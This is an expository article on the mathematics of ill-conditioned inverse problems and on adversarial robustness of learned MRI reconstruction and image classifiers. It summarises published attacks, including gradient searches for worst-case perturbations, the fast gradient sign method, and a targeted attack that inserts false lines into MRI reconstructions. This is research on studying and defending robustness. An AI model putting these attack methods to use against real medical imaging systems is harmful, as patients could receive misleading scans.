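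The answer can also be wrong when the data are clean. Suppose the readings are (1, 1.01). If Ben is speaking and the readings are exact, the answer (0.40, 0.60) is wrong by 0.56. If Anna is speaking and interference has added the 0.01, the same answer is wrong by 0.85. These errors add up to 1.41, the distance between the two sources. No method can make the sum smaller, because the readings are identical in both cases and it has to give them a single answer.

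Evangelista and colleagues prove a general form of this trade-off for any continuous reconstruction method, including a trained neural network. If a method is wrong by at most η on exact observations, some small observation error will make its answer wrong by at least the distance that error would move plain inversion's answer, minus η. Where the forward map is ill-conditioned, a method that is very accurate on clean data must therefore be unstable.

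### A limit that applies to every method

The argument about identical readings does not depend on linear algebra. Its general form uses the feasible set of an observation, which contains every signal that could have produced that observation with an error no larger than some budget ε:

F_y = {x : ‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ ε}

where f is the forward map without errors. Only signals that the analyst considers possible count.

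Suppose that two signals, x and x′, give exact observations no more than 2ε apart. The point halfway between those observations is within ε of each, so both signals belong to its feasible set. A decoder, meaning any method that turns an observation into an answer, returns some z for that point. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖,

so at least one of the two errors on the right is half of ‖x − x′‖ or more. Better software cannot get around this, and neither can more training data if both signals remain possible.

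Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023) prove a broader version in *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds*. The diameter of a feasible set is the largest distance between any two signals in it. They show that the worst error of the best possible decoder is between half the largest diameter over all observations and that full diameter. They also describe a decoder that achieves the smallest possible worst error by returning, for each observation, the point whose greatest distance from any signal in the feasible set is as small as possible.

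In the room with two microphones, an error budget of 0.005 means that the readings (1, 1.005) could come from Anna alone or from Ben alone, so any decoder will be wrong by at least 0.71 in at least one of the two cases. If those were the only two possibilities and the budget were any smaller, a decoder could pick the right one every time, even though the forward map and its condition number would be unchanged.

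If the voices can have any volume, the feasible set is an ellipse about 2 units long and 0.005 wide, centred on the answer that plain inversion gives. Plain inversion therefore has the smallest worst-case error of any method, with an error of up to 1. Regularisation can improve on it only when the analyst knows something more about the signals.

The engineer could instead change the forward map by moving the right microphone so that it picks up Ben twice as loudly as Anna. The matrix would then have rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the worst gain would fall from 200 to 2.6.

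Because nobody can list every image that a medical scanner might have to reconstruct, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, estimate the feasible set from examples. They run each example through the forward map, keep those whose results match a given observation to within the error budget, and find the largest distance between any two of them. This requires no decoder and no knowledge of the true image. Adding examples never lowers this distance, which converges to the feasible set's true diameter if the sampling eventually covers the possible images. A finite collection can therefore prove that an observation is ambiguous, but not that it is unambiguous.

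### Using prior knowledge to shrink the feasible set

Iagaru and colleagues point out that the feasible sets, unlike the condition number of a linear map, depend on which signals are possible. Prior knowledge about the signal can therefore keep errors small in an inversion that would otherwise be hopeless. The best-studied kind is sparsity, which means that only a few entries of the signal are nonzero.

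Consider three sources, A, B and C, and two detectors that record

P = A − 0.5B − 0.5C
Q = 0.87B − 0.87C

where a minus sign means that the detector records the source with its sign reversed. (The 0.87 is √3/2, rounded.) Raising all three sources by the same amount changes neither reading, so the map is not injective and the feasible sets are infinitely long. A neural network faces similar geometry when it represents more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

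Suppose, however, that only one source is ever active. Two possible signals then differ in at most two entries. Any such difference keeps at least 71% of its length when it passes through the detectors, because no two of the three sources come close to cancelling each other. Two signals in the same feasible set give observations at most 2ε apart, so the signals themselves are at most 2ε/0.71, or about 2.8ε, apart. A search through all the one-source signals that fit the observations therefore has an error of at most about 2.8ε.

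The restricted isometry property extends this reasoning to larger problems. For a matrix A, the constant δ_s is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖x‖²

holds for every signal x with at most s nonzero entries. The matrix has the property of order s if δ_s is below 1. It then nearly preserves the lengths of sparse signals if δ_s is small, whatever it does to the rest. In the example with three sources, δ₂ is 0.5. Signals with k nonzero entries call for a constant of order 2k, because the difference between two of them can have 2k nonzero entries.

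Trying every combination of nonzero entries soon becomes impossible in a large problem. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, analyse a much faster method that looks among the signals fitting the observation to within ε for the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. They prove that if the true signal has at most S nonzero entries and δ₃S + 3δ₄S < 2 (where 3S and 4S are the orders of the constants), then

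‖answer − truth‖ ≤ C·ε

for every error of length at most ε. The constant C is about 8.8 when the constant of order 4S is 1/5, and about 10.5 when it is 1/4. The bound requires no assumption that the errors are random, so it holds against an attacker who knows the whole system and chooses the worst error within the budget.

Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, found that a simpler condition is enough for signals with k nonzero entries, namely that δ₂k is below 1/√2, about 0.71. No higher threshold works for every matrix and every k. The three-source example meets this condition, and their formula guarantees an error of at most 11.8ε. This is about four times the limit for exhaustive search, but the fast method remains practical with thousands of sources.

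A large matrix has too many combinations of columns to check the property directly. Candes and colleagues list several kinds of random matrix that satisfy it with overwhelming probability. One kind records a random selection of the signal's frequencies, which is relevant to magnetic resonance imaging because the scanners measure images by frequency.

The guarantee covers errors in the observation but depends on the signal being sparse. An attacker who controls sources B and C can set both to −1, which gives the readings P = 1 and Q = 0. Source A alone at strength 1 gives the same readings. The attacker has imitated a source they do not control by breaking the rule that only one source is active, without introducing any measurement error. Candes and colleagues extend their theorem to signals that are only approximately sparse, but the error bound grows with the total size of the entries outside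 the S largest. When an attacker supplies one of the signals, the guarantee can be relied on only if something forces that signal to stay in the class that the proof assumes.

### Closely spaced points of light

Sparsity also doesn't help when the instrument takes the wrong measurements. A telescope blurs each star into a spot, which means it records the low frequencies of the image and loses the high ones. Super-resolution means trying to recover detail finer than the blur. In the standard mathematical version, the signal consists of k points on a circle of length 1, each with its own strength, and the instrument records all frequencies up to a cut-off m.

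With exact data, the points are recoverable however close together they are. Moitra (2014) notes in *Super-resolution, Extremal Functions and the Condition Number of Vandermonde Matrices* that a method from 1795, due to Prony, already works without noise when m = k. Noise changes this completely. Moitra shows that the outcome then depends on Δ, the smallest distance between two points of the signal. If m is greater than 1/Δ + 1, the condition number κ of the matrix that governs the recovery satisfies

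κ² ≤ (m + 1/Δ − 1) / (m − 1/Δ − 1).

For points at least 0.01 apart and m = 201, this gives κ ≤ 1.7, so recovery is very stable. But if m is below 1/Δ by some fixed percentage, nobody can tell some pairs of signals apart unless the noise is exponentially small in the number of points.

Moitra constructs such a pair from a row of evenly spaced points whose contributions almost cancel at every frequency the instrument records. The odd-numbered points form one signal, and the even-numbered points, with the signs of their strengths reversed, form the other. The difference between the two signals is the original row, which the instrument hardly registers, so their observations are nearly the same. Yet the signals have no point in common, and the points within each are twice as far apart as in the original row. With any realistic error budget, both signals belong to the same feasible set, and the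 half-distance limit applies.

*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution* (Candès and Fernandez-Granda, 2012) considers recovering detail four times finer than the data would normally allow. In that case, at least one signal on 48 neighbouring grid points keeps less than 7 × 10⁻⁶⁸ of its size after passing through the instrument. Even when the aim is only 5% more resolution, a signal on 256 neighbouring points can shrink to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, close to the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

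Candès and Fernandez-Granda also prove that if the points are at least 2/m apart and m is at least 128, the true signal is the one with the smallest total strength among all signals that fit exact data. When the data are noisy and these points lie on a grid, the error in the recovered signal is at most a constant times the noise times the square of the super-resolution factor, which is how many times finer the grid is than the data would normally allow. The noise may be adversarial, so this bound, too, holds for all noise of a bounded size.

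Between these extremes, the error depends on how many points crowd together. The statistician David Donoho showed that it grows as a power of the super-resolution factor, with an exponent that depends on the crowding. *Dynamic super-resolution in particle tracking problems* (2022) summarises later, sharper results for clusters. The error in the strengths of p clustered points grows in proportion to the factor raised to the power 2p − 1. Ignoring constants, a factor of 10 multiplies the noise by 1,000 for a pair of points and by 100,000 for three. The error for an isolated point stays proportional to the noise.

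Random tests would reveal this problem, unlike the one in the system with one weak direction in 10,000. Candès and Fernandez-Granda stress that a large family of signals on the same 48 points shrinks almost as much as the worst-case signal. Moitra's pairs also remain indistinguishable under random Gaussian noise, unless the noise is exponentially small.

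## Testing learned image reconstruction against worst-case errors

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) offers a fair test of the ill-conditioning explanation, because engineers know the forward map, which takes an image to its measurements, and can partly choose it. A scanner measures how strongly an image contains each spatial frequency, a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. Measuring every frequency is slow, so scanners often skip most of them to save money and spare the patient a long scan.

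The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the image, e is the noise, and A takes the image's Fourier transform and keeps only the chosen frequencies. With a single receiver coil, each measured frequency has a singular value of 1 and each skipped frequency has a singular value of 0, because a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths. The scanner therefore records part of the image at full strength and the rest not at all, whereas the two microphones recorded one combination of the voices faintly. Several coils supply extra information, and the singular values are then generally not just 0 and 1.

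The images that A sends to zero form its kernel. In one of the experiments below, A keeps 17,178 of a knee image's 102,400 frequencies, so the kernel has 85,222 dimensions. An arbitrary image therefore cannot be recovered, even in principle, so a reconstruction method has to rely on information about what knee images look like.

The simplest method, zero-filling, uses no such knowledge. It sets the missing frequencies to zero and reverses the Fourier transform, which never amplifies an error but gives a poor image. Total-variation minimisation is a classical form of regularisation. Among the images that match the measurements to within the noise, it seeks the one whose neighbouring pixels differ least in total, which favours even patches with few edges. A learned method trains a neural network on pairs of incomplete measurements and full images. Many of these pairs come from fastMRI, a public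 collection of knee and brain scans.

### Searching for the worst error

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, describe a standard way to attack such a method. If R is the method and x is a known image, they look for the error e that maximises

‖R(Ax + e) − x‖, subject to ‖e‖ ≤ ε.

The search starts from a small random error e and runs the reconstruction. It then calculates the gradient and takes a step in the direction that increases the damage fastest. If e has become longer than ε, the search shortens it to fit the limit. After many steps from several random starting points, the researchers keep the most harmful error.

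This is a white-box attack, since computing the gradient requires full access to the method. Total-variation minimisation has no network to differentiate, so Genzel and colleagues wrote out the steps of its iterative solver as one long calculation and differentiated that. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that a method is safe, because the search can get stuck on an error that is bad but not the worst.

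Genzel and colleagues point out that medical imaging rarely has an actual adversary. The attack is still useful because it shows how badly an error of a given size could affect the image.

### How accuracy limits stability

Evangelista and colleagues proved a trade-off between accuracy on exact data and stability, which means that such an attack must succeed for some problems. Their proof covers injective linear forward maps, as in deblurring, where the observation contains at least as many numbers as the image. Let R be any continuous method whose error on exact observations is at most η for every possible image.

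Take a true image x and another possible image x′ whose exact observation is within ε of that of x. Let e = Ax′ − Ax be the difference between the two observations. Adding e to the observation of x produces exactly the observation of x′:

Ax + e = Ax′.

The method must then return something within η of x′. By the triangle inequality, its distance from the true image x is

‖R(Ax + e) − x‖ ≥ ‖x′ − x‖ − η.

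The pseudoinverse A† carries out plain inversion, so A†e = A†A(x′ − x) = x′ − x. Substituting this gives the lemma:

‖R(Ax + e) − x‖ ≥ ‖A†e‖ − η.

If ‖A†e‖ is smaller than η, the right-hand side is negative, so the lemma gives no information. The bound matters when A is ill-conditioned and x′ can differ from x along A's weakest direction, where plain inversion magnifies errors most.

Suppose a network recovers every pair of voices in the room with two microphones to within η = 0.1 from exact readings. A reading error of length 0.01 along the weak direction moves plain inversion's answer by 2, so the network's answer must be wrong by at least 1.9. Evangelista and colleagues also calculate how small a harmful error can be. They call a method stable up to a given size if every reading error within that size leaves the answer wrong by less than η plus the reading error's length. When every signal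 is possible and the smallest singular value, σ_min, is below 1, this size is at most 2ησ_min/(1 − σ_min), or about 0.001 for this network.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. Evangelista and colleagues give the example of a method that ignores the observation and always returns the average image, which makes it perfectly stable. The trade-off is much weaker if no two possible images differ mainly along the weak direction, because the harmful x′ needed for the proof is then unavailable. The lemma also requires accuracy on all possible images, a much stronger condition than a good average score on a test set.

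### Two images that the scanner can hardly distinguish

Undersampled MRI breaks the lemma's assumption that A is injective. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, avoid this assumption by considering just two images. Suppose a method recovers both x and x′ to within η from exact measurements, and let d = ‖A(x − x′)‖ be the distance between those measurements. Changing the measurements from Ax to Ax′ moves them by d but moves the method's output by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η. The method must therefore amplify this change by a factor of at least

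(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / d.

If the images differ by 1, their measurements differ by d = 0.01, and η is 0.1, the factor is 80. It grows without limit as d shrinks.

In MRI, the ill-conditioning that matters is a large ratio ‖x − x′‖/‖A(x − x′)‖ for some pair of realistic images x and x′. This ratio can be very large even if every realistic image gives a different observation. Zero-filling does not amplify measurement errors, but a method that recovers fine detail has to use small differences in the measured frequencies to choose between images that differ mostly in the skipped frequencies.

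The 2020 version of *The troublesome kernel* had the subtitle "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable". It used the term "kernel awareness" for what unstable methods lack. A kernel-aware method does not try to distinguish images whose difference lies in or near the kernel. Sparse recovery can be kernel-aware because, under the restricted isometry property, no two sufficiently sparse signals differ mainly in the kernel. The revised version no longer singles out deep learning in its subtitle, and most of its theorems cover any reconstruction method. It also mentions reports of similar, though arguably less dramatic, problems in classical methods.

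Making a network's output agree with the measurements doesn't solve this problem, because x and x′ both agree with them to within the noise.

The revised version also covers methods that recover x well and x′ badly. A bad result on x′ does not by itself make a method unstable, since a method that returned x both times would be perfectly stable. But if the error on x′ is larger than ‖x − x′‖ plus the error on x, the output must change, again by the triangle inequality.

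A stable method can also fail when it correctly recovers an image containing a detail that the scanner hardly registers. Removing the detail barely changes the measurements, so the method returns almost the same image, with the detail still in it. Researchers call a realistic but false feature like this a hallucination. Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network that accurately recovered a brain image from 20% of the frequencies, including two artificial details, a Mickey Mouse figure and a thumb. When they removed the figure from the original image, it still appeared in the reconstruction. The thumb did not reappear in the same way. The theorem covers only details in or near the kernel, so the thumb probably left a clearer trace in the measurements.

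Image reconstruction methods can hallucinate without an attacker. Gottschling and colleagues prove that any method with a small error on a finite training set will hallucinate on infinitely many larger classes of images that contain the training set. They also prove that an algorithm can compute networks with small errors across a class of images if the class is known. More information about the possible images can therefore help, but a low training error doesn't provide that information.

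### How large an invented detail can be

Iagaru and colleagues use the worst-case kernel size to bound how large invented details can be. This is the largest distance between two possible images that can produce the same measurements when the noise is within a given budget. It equals the diameter of the largest feasible set.

The bound applies to methods whose outputs are always realistic, meaning they belong to the class of possible images, and consistent, meaning that running them through the forward map gives the observed measurements to within the noise budget. Such an output belongs to the same feasible set as the true image, so the two can't be further apart than the worst-case kernel size, and the method can't invent a detail larger than that. This guarantee is strong if the kernel size is small, but it requires knowing the class of possible images and checking that the network's outputs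 always stay within it.

Smaller inventions are unavoidable under certain conditions. Suppose the feasible set for some measurements has diameter D, and choose any size η below D/2. A method that returns only realistic images will invent a detail of size η for at least one possible true image if either of these is true:

- Its output stays within η of a single image however noise within the budget changes the measurements.
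- Its outputs are consistent, and for the given measurements it returns either one image or a group of images no more than η apart.

This follows from the half-distance limit, because some possible true image always lies at least D/2 from whatever the method returns. The theorem shows that the measurements can't rule out such images, but not how often patients have them.

Iagaru and colleagues illustrated the effect of noise by shrinking images of handwritten digits and training networks to restore them, with no 1s, 3s or 4s in the training data. No two shrunken images in the collection were identical, but the closest were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. The network trained without noise produced no visible false details on the first 100 test images, even for the digits missing from training. Networks trained with noise of size 0.3 or 0.6 did produce false details, more often at 0.6, and one 4 came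 out as a 9. A network trained to ignore changes of that size must also ignore some differences between digits. The network trained without noise avoids this, but by the argument about two images, it must be very sensitive to small changes in its input.

For MRI, the researchers used more than 16,500 brain images and a forward map that measured about an eighth of the frequencies. Even the two closest sets of measurements differed by too much to count as noise, so the natural images gave no useful estimate of the kernel size. The researchers therefore made their own image pairs by taking a detail from one scan, removing the part that the scanner would register, and blending the rest into another scan.

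Some of the results still looked realistic, including added blood vessels and a pineal cyst. A U-Net, a common network for processing images, gave nearly the same reconstruction with and without these details, so a real cyst of this kind would not appear in the reconstruction. A larger mass left a clear trace in the measurements, and the part left after removing that trace no longer looked much like the mass. The scanner's blind spots can therefore hide some medically relevant features, but not all.

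In a larger test, Iagaru and colleagues replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, and kept 1,686 of 2,000 pairs after filtering. The U-Net's worst error on a pair was usually larger than the theoretical minimum, which is half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. So a substantial part of these errors comes from the forward map.

### Networks that held up under attack

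These theorems don't determine how a particular trained network will behave. Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation on simulated signals, handwritten digits, artificial images of ellipses and fastMRI knee scans. In every setting, they found learned methods that were at least as robust as total-variation minimisation.

The comparison was demanding, because total-variation minimisation has proven error bounds for suitable signals, and the researchers tuned it to the noise. On the knee scans, where A kept the frequencies along 50 lines through the centre of the frequency plane, the networks had smaller errors at every level of attack. Total-variation minimisation blurred fine structures, while the networks' images stayed sharp. Under the largest perturbations, the networks' images showed false vessel-like structures in the fat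 around the knee, but the central region changed little. Random noise of the same size did not noticeably degrade the networks' images.

The ellipses provide more direct evidence about the cause. The networks' errors were almost invisible when the perturbation was up to 3% of the length of the measurements, but false ellipses appeared at the highest perturbation level. Genzel and colleagues then used total-variation minimisation to reconstruct measurements they had altered to attack a network. The same false ellipses appeared, so the attack had put them into the data rather than exploiting a quirk of the network, as the ill-conditioning explanation predicts. However, attacks designed for total-variation minimisation did not work on the networks, so those attacks exploited a weakness of that method.

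Vulnerability also depends on which frequencies are measured. The original fastMRI challenge leaves out whole parallel lines of frequencies. Under this scheme, A kept about 23% of the frequencies instead of 17%, yet both a network and total-variation minimisation became more vulnerable and produced false lines. Genzel and colleagues explain that with this pattern, vertical features in the image lie closer to the kernel. The two experiments used different versions of the data, so their noise levels are not directly comparable, but both methods produced similar artefacts, which again suggests that the forward map contributes to the problem.

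Training can cause instability beyond what the forward map makes unavoidable. Genzel and colleagues trained the same network on digits with and without jittering, which adds random noise to the measurements during training. Without jittering, the network's error rose sharply when the attack reached about 15% of the length of the measurement vector. With jittering, the network remained much more stable. The failure without jittering also shows that the search for attacks could detect a serious instability, which makes the good results for the other networks more convincing.

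Ordinary medical training data can have the same defect. Researchers often create the target image from a full scan, then delete some of the scan's frequencies to create the input. The noise in the remaining frequencies is also present in the target, so the network learns to treat the input as exact. Adding fresh noise to the input, known as jittering, corrects this but doesn't remove ambiguity. Iagaru and colleagues note that jittering can't protect against hallucinations, because even a very stable method must output one image from the feasible set.

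### False lines in fastMRI reconstructions

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. Their attack tries to insert a false detail, a short white line in the centre of the image, without needing the true image. They first reconstruct the scan normally and draw the line on the result. They then search for a perturbation that makes the reconstruction match the altered image where the line is and the original reconstruction everywhere else.

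They attacked two pretrained networks, a U-Net and an E2E-VarNet. The E2E-VarNet alternates learned corrections with steps that make the image more consistent with the measurements. For each scan, they compared the zero-filled images before and after the perturbation, then did the same for the networks' reconstructions. The table gives the average results. The relative change is the normalised root-mean-square error, with the standard deviation in brackets for the reconstructions. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is in decibels and is higher when two images are more alike. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images, and it rounded to 1.00 for the zero-filled images in every row.

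| Network and scans | Relative change, zero-filled | Relative change, reconstruction | PSNR, zero-filled | PSNR, reconstruction | Structural similarity, reconstruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 (0.33) | 55.60 | 34.24 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 (0.13) | 50.35 | 28.48 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 (1.07) | 61.72 | 26.00 | 0.68 |
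| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 (0.18) | 50.69 | 31.70 | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 (0.10) | 60.10 | 41.72 | 0.98 |

A change of 1% or 2% in the zero-filled image became a change of 10% to 76% in the reconstruction. The amplification is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because a rounded value of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Results also varied widely around the averages, and for the U-Net on brain scans the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Buğday and colleagues report that the distortions often spread well beyond the line, and in knee scans could alter the apparent shape of the joint.

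These figures show that the networks are unstable, but not how often the attack produced a convincing false line. As a measure of success, Buğday and colleagues report that the quantity their search minimises, an average of squared pixel differences, was almost always about 10⁻⁸ or less. How close a match that represents depends on how bright the pixels are. For E2E-VarNet on knee scans, an average change of 42% is compatible with a value that small only if typical pixel values are at most a few ten-thousandths. In that case, a value of 10⁻⁸ doesn't mean that the reconstruction closely matched its target.

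The limit on the perturbation needs the same caution. The attack could change each measurement by at most 10⁻⁶, which would be negligible for measurements close to 1 but ten times as large as measurements of 10⁻⁷. Buğday and colleagues do not give the scale of the raw data, so the change in the zero-filled image is the best available guide to the perturbation's relative size. A fixed limit for each measurement also allows proportionally larger changes at high frequencies, where the signal is usually weakest.

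Another problem is that the pseudocode restricts the real part of every altered measurement to between 0 and 1. The real parts of MRI measurements can be negative, so applying this step to unscaled measurements would erase much of the data. The error could be only in the written description, but anyone repeating the experiment should check this step first.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Buğday and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Genzel and colleagues and that researchers have not reached a consensus. They also cite a 2021 comparison by Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, which found that both networks and classical methods were vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

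Perturbation size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A change of 1% to 2% is within the range that Genzel and colleagues tested on the ellipses, where the networks' errors were almost invisible up to 3%. With a single coil and a length-preserving Fourier transform, a perturbation has the same relative size in the frequencies as in the zero-filled image. The comparison is less exact with several coils, and the two groups used different images.

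Training is a more likely cause. Genzel and colleagues added noise while training their networks, whereas Buğday and colleagues used pretrained ones. If those pretrained networks were trained on full scans with some frequencies deleted and no noise added, they had the same defect that made Genzel and colleagues' own network unstable. The pattern of measured frequencies may also have contributed. Genzel and colleagues got their best MRI results with a pattern of lines through the centre and found the original fastMRI pattern less robust.

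The attacks also had different goals. Genzel and colleagues maximised the error over the whole image, and they acknowledge that this measure can miss small features that matter to a doctor. An attack aimed at a particular spot might have revealed more weaknesses in their networks. But Buğday and colleagues' table also uses whole-image measures, and the changes in it are large, so the choice of target can't account for all of the difference.

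The later study does not include a direct comparison with a classical method. Buğday and colleagues used total-variation minimisation only to look for signs of an attack, assuming that it would not hallucinate. They measured how far its images differed from the network's before and after the perturbation. The two sets of differences overlapped almost completely, so the test can't reliably detect the attack. The two methods may already have disagreed so much that the false detail made little difference, or the perturbation may have affected both, as it did with the false ellipses.

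Buğday and colleagues also conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the search selects each perturbation for its effect. Gottschling and colleagues prove that instabilities are not rare events, but only in the sense that their probability is not zero, as Buğday and colleagues explain. In the networks that Genzel and colleagues tested, random noise did much less harm than noise of the same size chosen to cause errors.

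The disagreement is therefore mostly about particular networks and their training. To settle it, researchers would need to attack the same networks, trained with and without noise, using the same frequencies and limiting the size of the perturbation relative to the measurements. They would also need to run the targeted attack against total-variation minimisation.

Even a stable reconstruction may not prevent errors in a system that uses it. Genzel and colleagues passed reconstructed digits to a classifier and attacked the reconstruction method and classifier together. They found perturbations that left a 9 easily recognisable to a person but made the classifier give the wrong digit, whether the reconstruction came from a network or from total-variation minimisation.

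## Testing image classifiers with adversarial examples

An image classifier gives an image a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its safety depends on how far a small change to the image can move the scores compared with how far apart they were originally. The condition number of the map from pixels to scores is a poor guide to this safety, because the classifier doesn't have to reconstruct the image and can discard most of it and still be right.

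A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from an image x and chooses between two classes by the score's sign. Adding a change e to the image moves the score by w·e, so the shortest change that flips the answer has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A large gain ‖w‖ doesn't make the classifier easier to fool if the score's magnitude is proportionally large.

The half-distance limit also applies to image classifiers. If two images of different classes are at most 2ε apart, no classifier can withstand every change of size ε. But a photograph of a cat is usually much further than 2ε from any photograph of a truck, so the limit is rarely the reason a classifier confuses them after an invisible change.

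### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation of these examples. Suppose an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε. The most harmful attack raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn.

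With 10,000 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 in size and a change of 0.01 per input, the score moves by 10 if each change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.1. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Earlier researchers had attributed the vulnerability to extreme nonlinearity.

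This idea led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that requires very little computation. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

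They also tried adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. This reduced the error rate under the same attack to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

### Large random noise as a test

Random noise is also a poor way to find the weakness. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image they attacked successfully, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes, up to ten times as large as the attack. Most of the images kept their correct label even at the largest size, which made the aeroplane in one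 example hard for a person to make out.

Their theoretical model shows how this can happen. The two classes fill two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, with centres 0.1 apart, and the classifier checks which side of the midpoint an image is on. In high dimensions, almost every point in a ball has nearly the same coordinate as the centre along any given direction. So although the balls overlap, nearly all the images are on the correct side, about 0.05 from the boundary.

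A colour image of a common size has 196,608 values. In that many dimensions, an attack of length 0.1 works on practically every image. A random perturbation of length 2.5 usually moves the image only about 0.006 towards or away from the boundary, and the paper's theorem implies that it changes the classifier's answer with a probability of at most about two in a billion.

This classifier uses the one informative coordinate with a gain of exactly 1, so it doesn't amplify anything. No other classifier would be more accurate without more knowledge of the data. It is vulnerable because the difference between the classes is small compared with the size of the images.

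Sutton and colleagues also found that training with large random noise barely reduced vulnerability and greatly reduced accuracy. Jittering, by contrast, made the network for reconstructing digits much more stable. This is probably because amplified noise always adds to a reconstruction's squared error, whereas a classifier's loss may hardly change until the noise moves an image close to the decision boundary.

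### When the boundary tilts

The calculation with 10,000 inputs leaves out the size of the original score. If every weight is 0.1 and the average pixel value is 0.5, that score is 500, and a shift of 10 makes little difference. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue more generally that high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier more vulnerable, because the score and the shift grow in the same proportion when inputs are added with the same typical values and weights.

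They tested this by enlarging MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The average change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have more than 50 times as many pixels.

They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its output only by turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which anyone would notice.

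Tanay and Griffin instead attribute adversarial examples to decision boundaries that tilt until they lie close to the data. Suppose the first number in each image is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the second is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that adds the first number to 100 times the second classifies all these images correctly. But lowering the second number by 0.012 turns a positive score negative. If the classifier used only the first number, an attacker would have to lower that number by more than 1 to do the same.

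This resembles ill-conditioned inversion, because the classifier puts a very large weight on a direction in which the data hardly vary. Regularisation is the remedy for both. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation brought the boundary close to the one halfway between the class averages, while weak regularisation let it tilt and produced much stronger adversarial examples. In the two-number example, regularisation doesn't reduce accuracy, because the second number carries no information about the class.

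Many deep networks are linear only within separate regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, and that the fast gradient sign direction tends to cross more of them than a random direction does. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image, though the number of regions crossed doesn't show how much the slope changes between them. The fast gradient sign attack can work even so, as long as the gradient points roughly the right way.

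### Feature compression

In one theoretical example, a classifier carries out an ill-conditioned inversion. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, consider d images, each with its own label and each made of d random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They require the network to give each image a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for all the others. A linear network without bias terms must then multiply its input by the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the images. The condition number of this matrix typically grows in proportion to d.

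If d is 10,000, each image has a length of about 100, and even the closest images are roughly 141 apart. A classifier that picks the nearest training image can therefore tolerate any change shorter than about 70.

The network is much more fragile. Its score for each label has to be zero on the other 9,999 images, so the score can respond only to the part of that label's image that is perpendicular to all the others. That part typically has a length of about 1, while the whole image has a length of 100. Gao and colleagues call this reliance on a small part of the signal "feature compression". They prove that a change of roughly constant length, however large d is, can replace one label with another. The network's robustness is therefore about 1/√d of the best possible, or a hundredth in this case.

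They also argue that the gap between random and worst-case errors can't explain the fragility, because robust classifiers have the same gap. In their example, the nearest-image classifier tolerates random changes of length proportional to d and worst-case changes of length proportional to √d. The network tolerates random changes of length proportional to √d and worst-case changes of a length that doesn't grow with d. The gap is a factor of √d in both cases.

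The title's claim to have found the root cause goes beyond what this theorem proves. A linear network with bias terms can apply the nearest-image rule exactly, by giving image xᵢ the score xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖²/2. The fragility therefore comes from requiring scores of exactly 0 and 1, which forces the network to invert the matrix. Neither the images nor a linear design makes it unavoidable. Gao and colleagues extend their results to deeper and nonlinear networks and report that trained networks, including some for ImageNet photographs, match the theory well.

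### Predictive features that break easily

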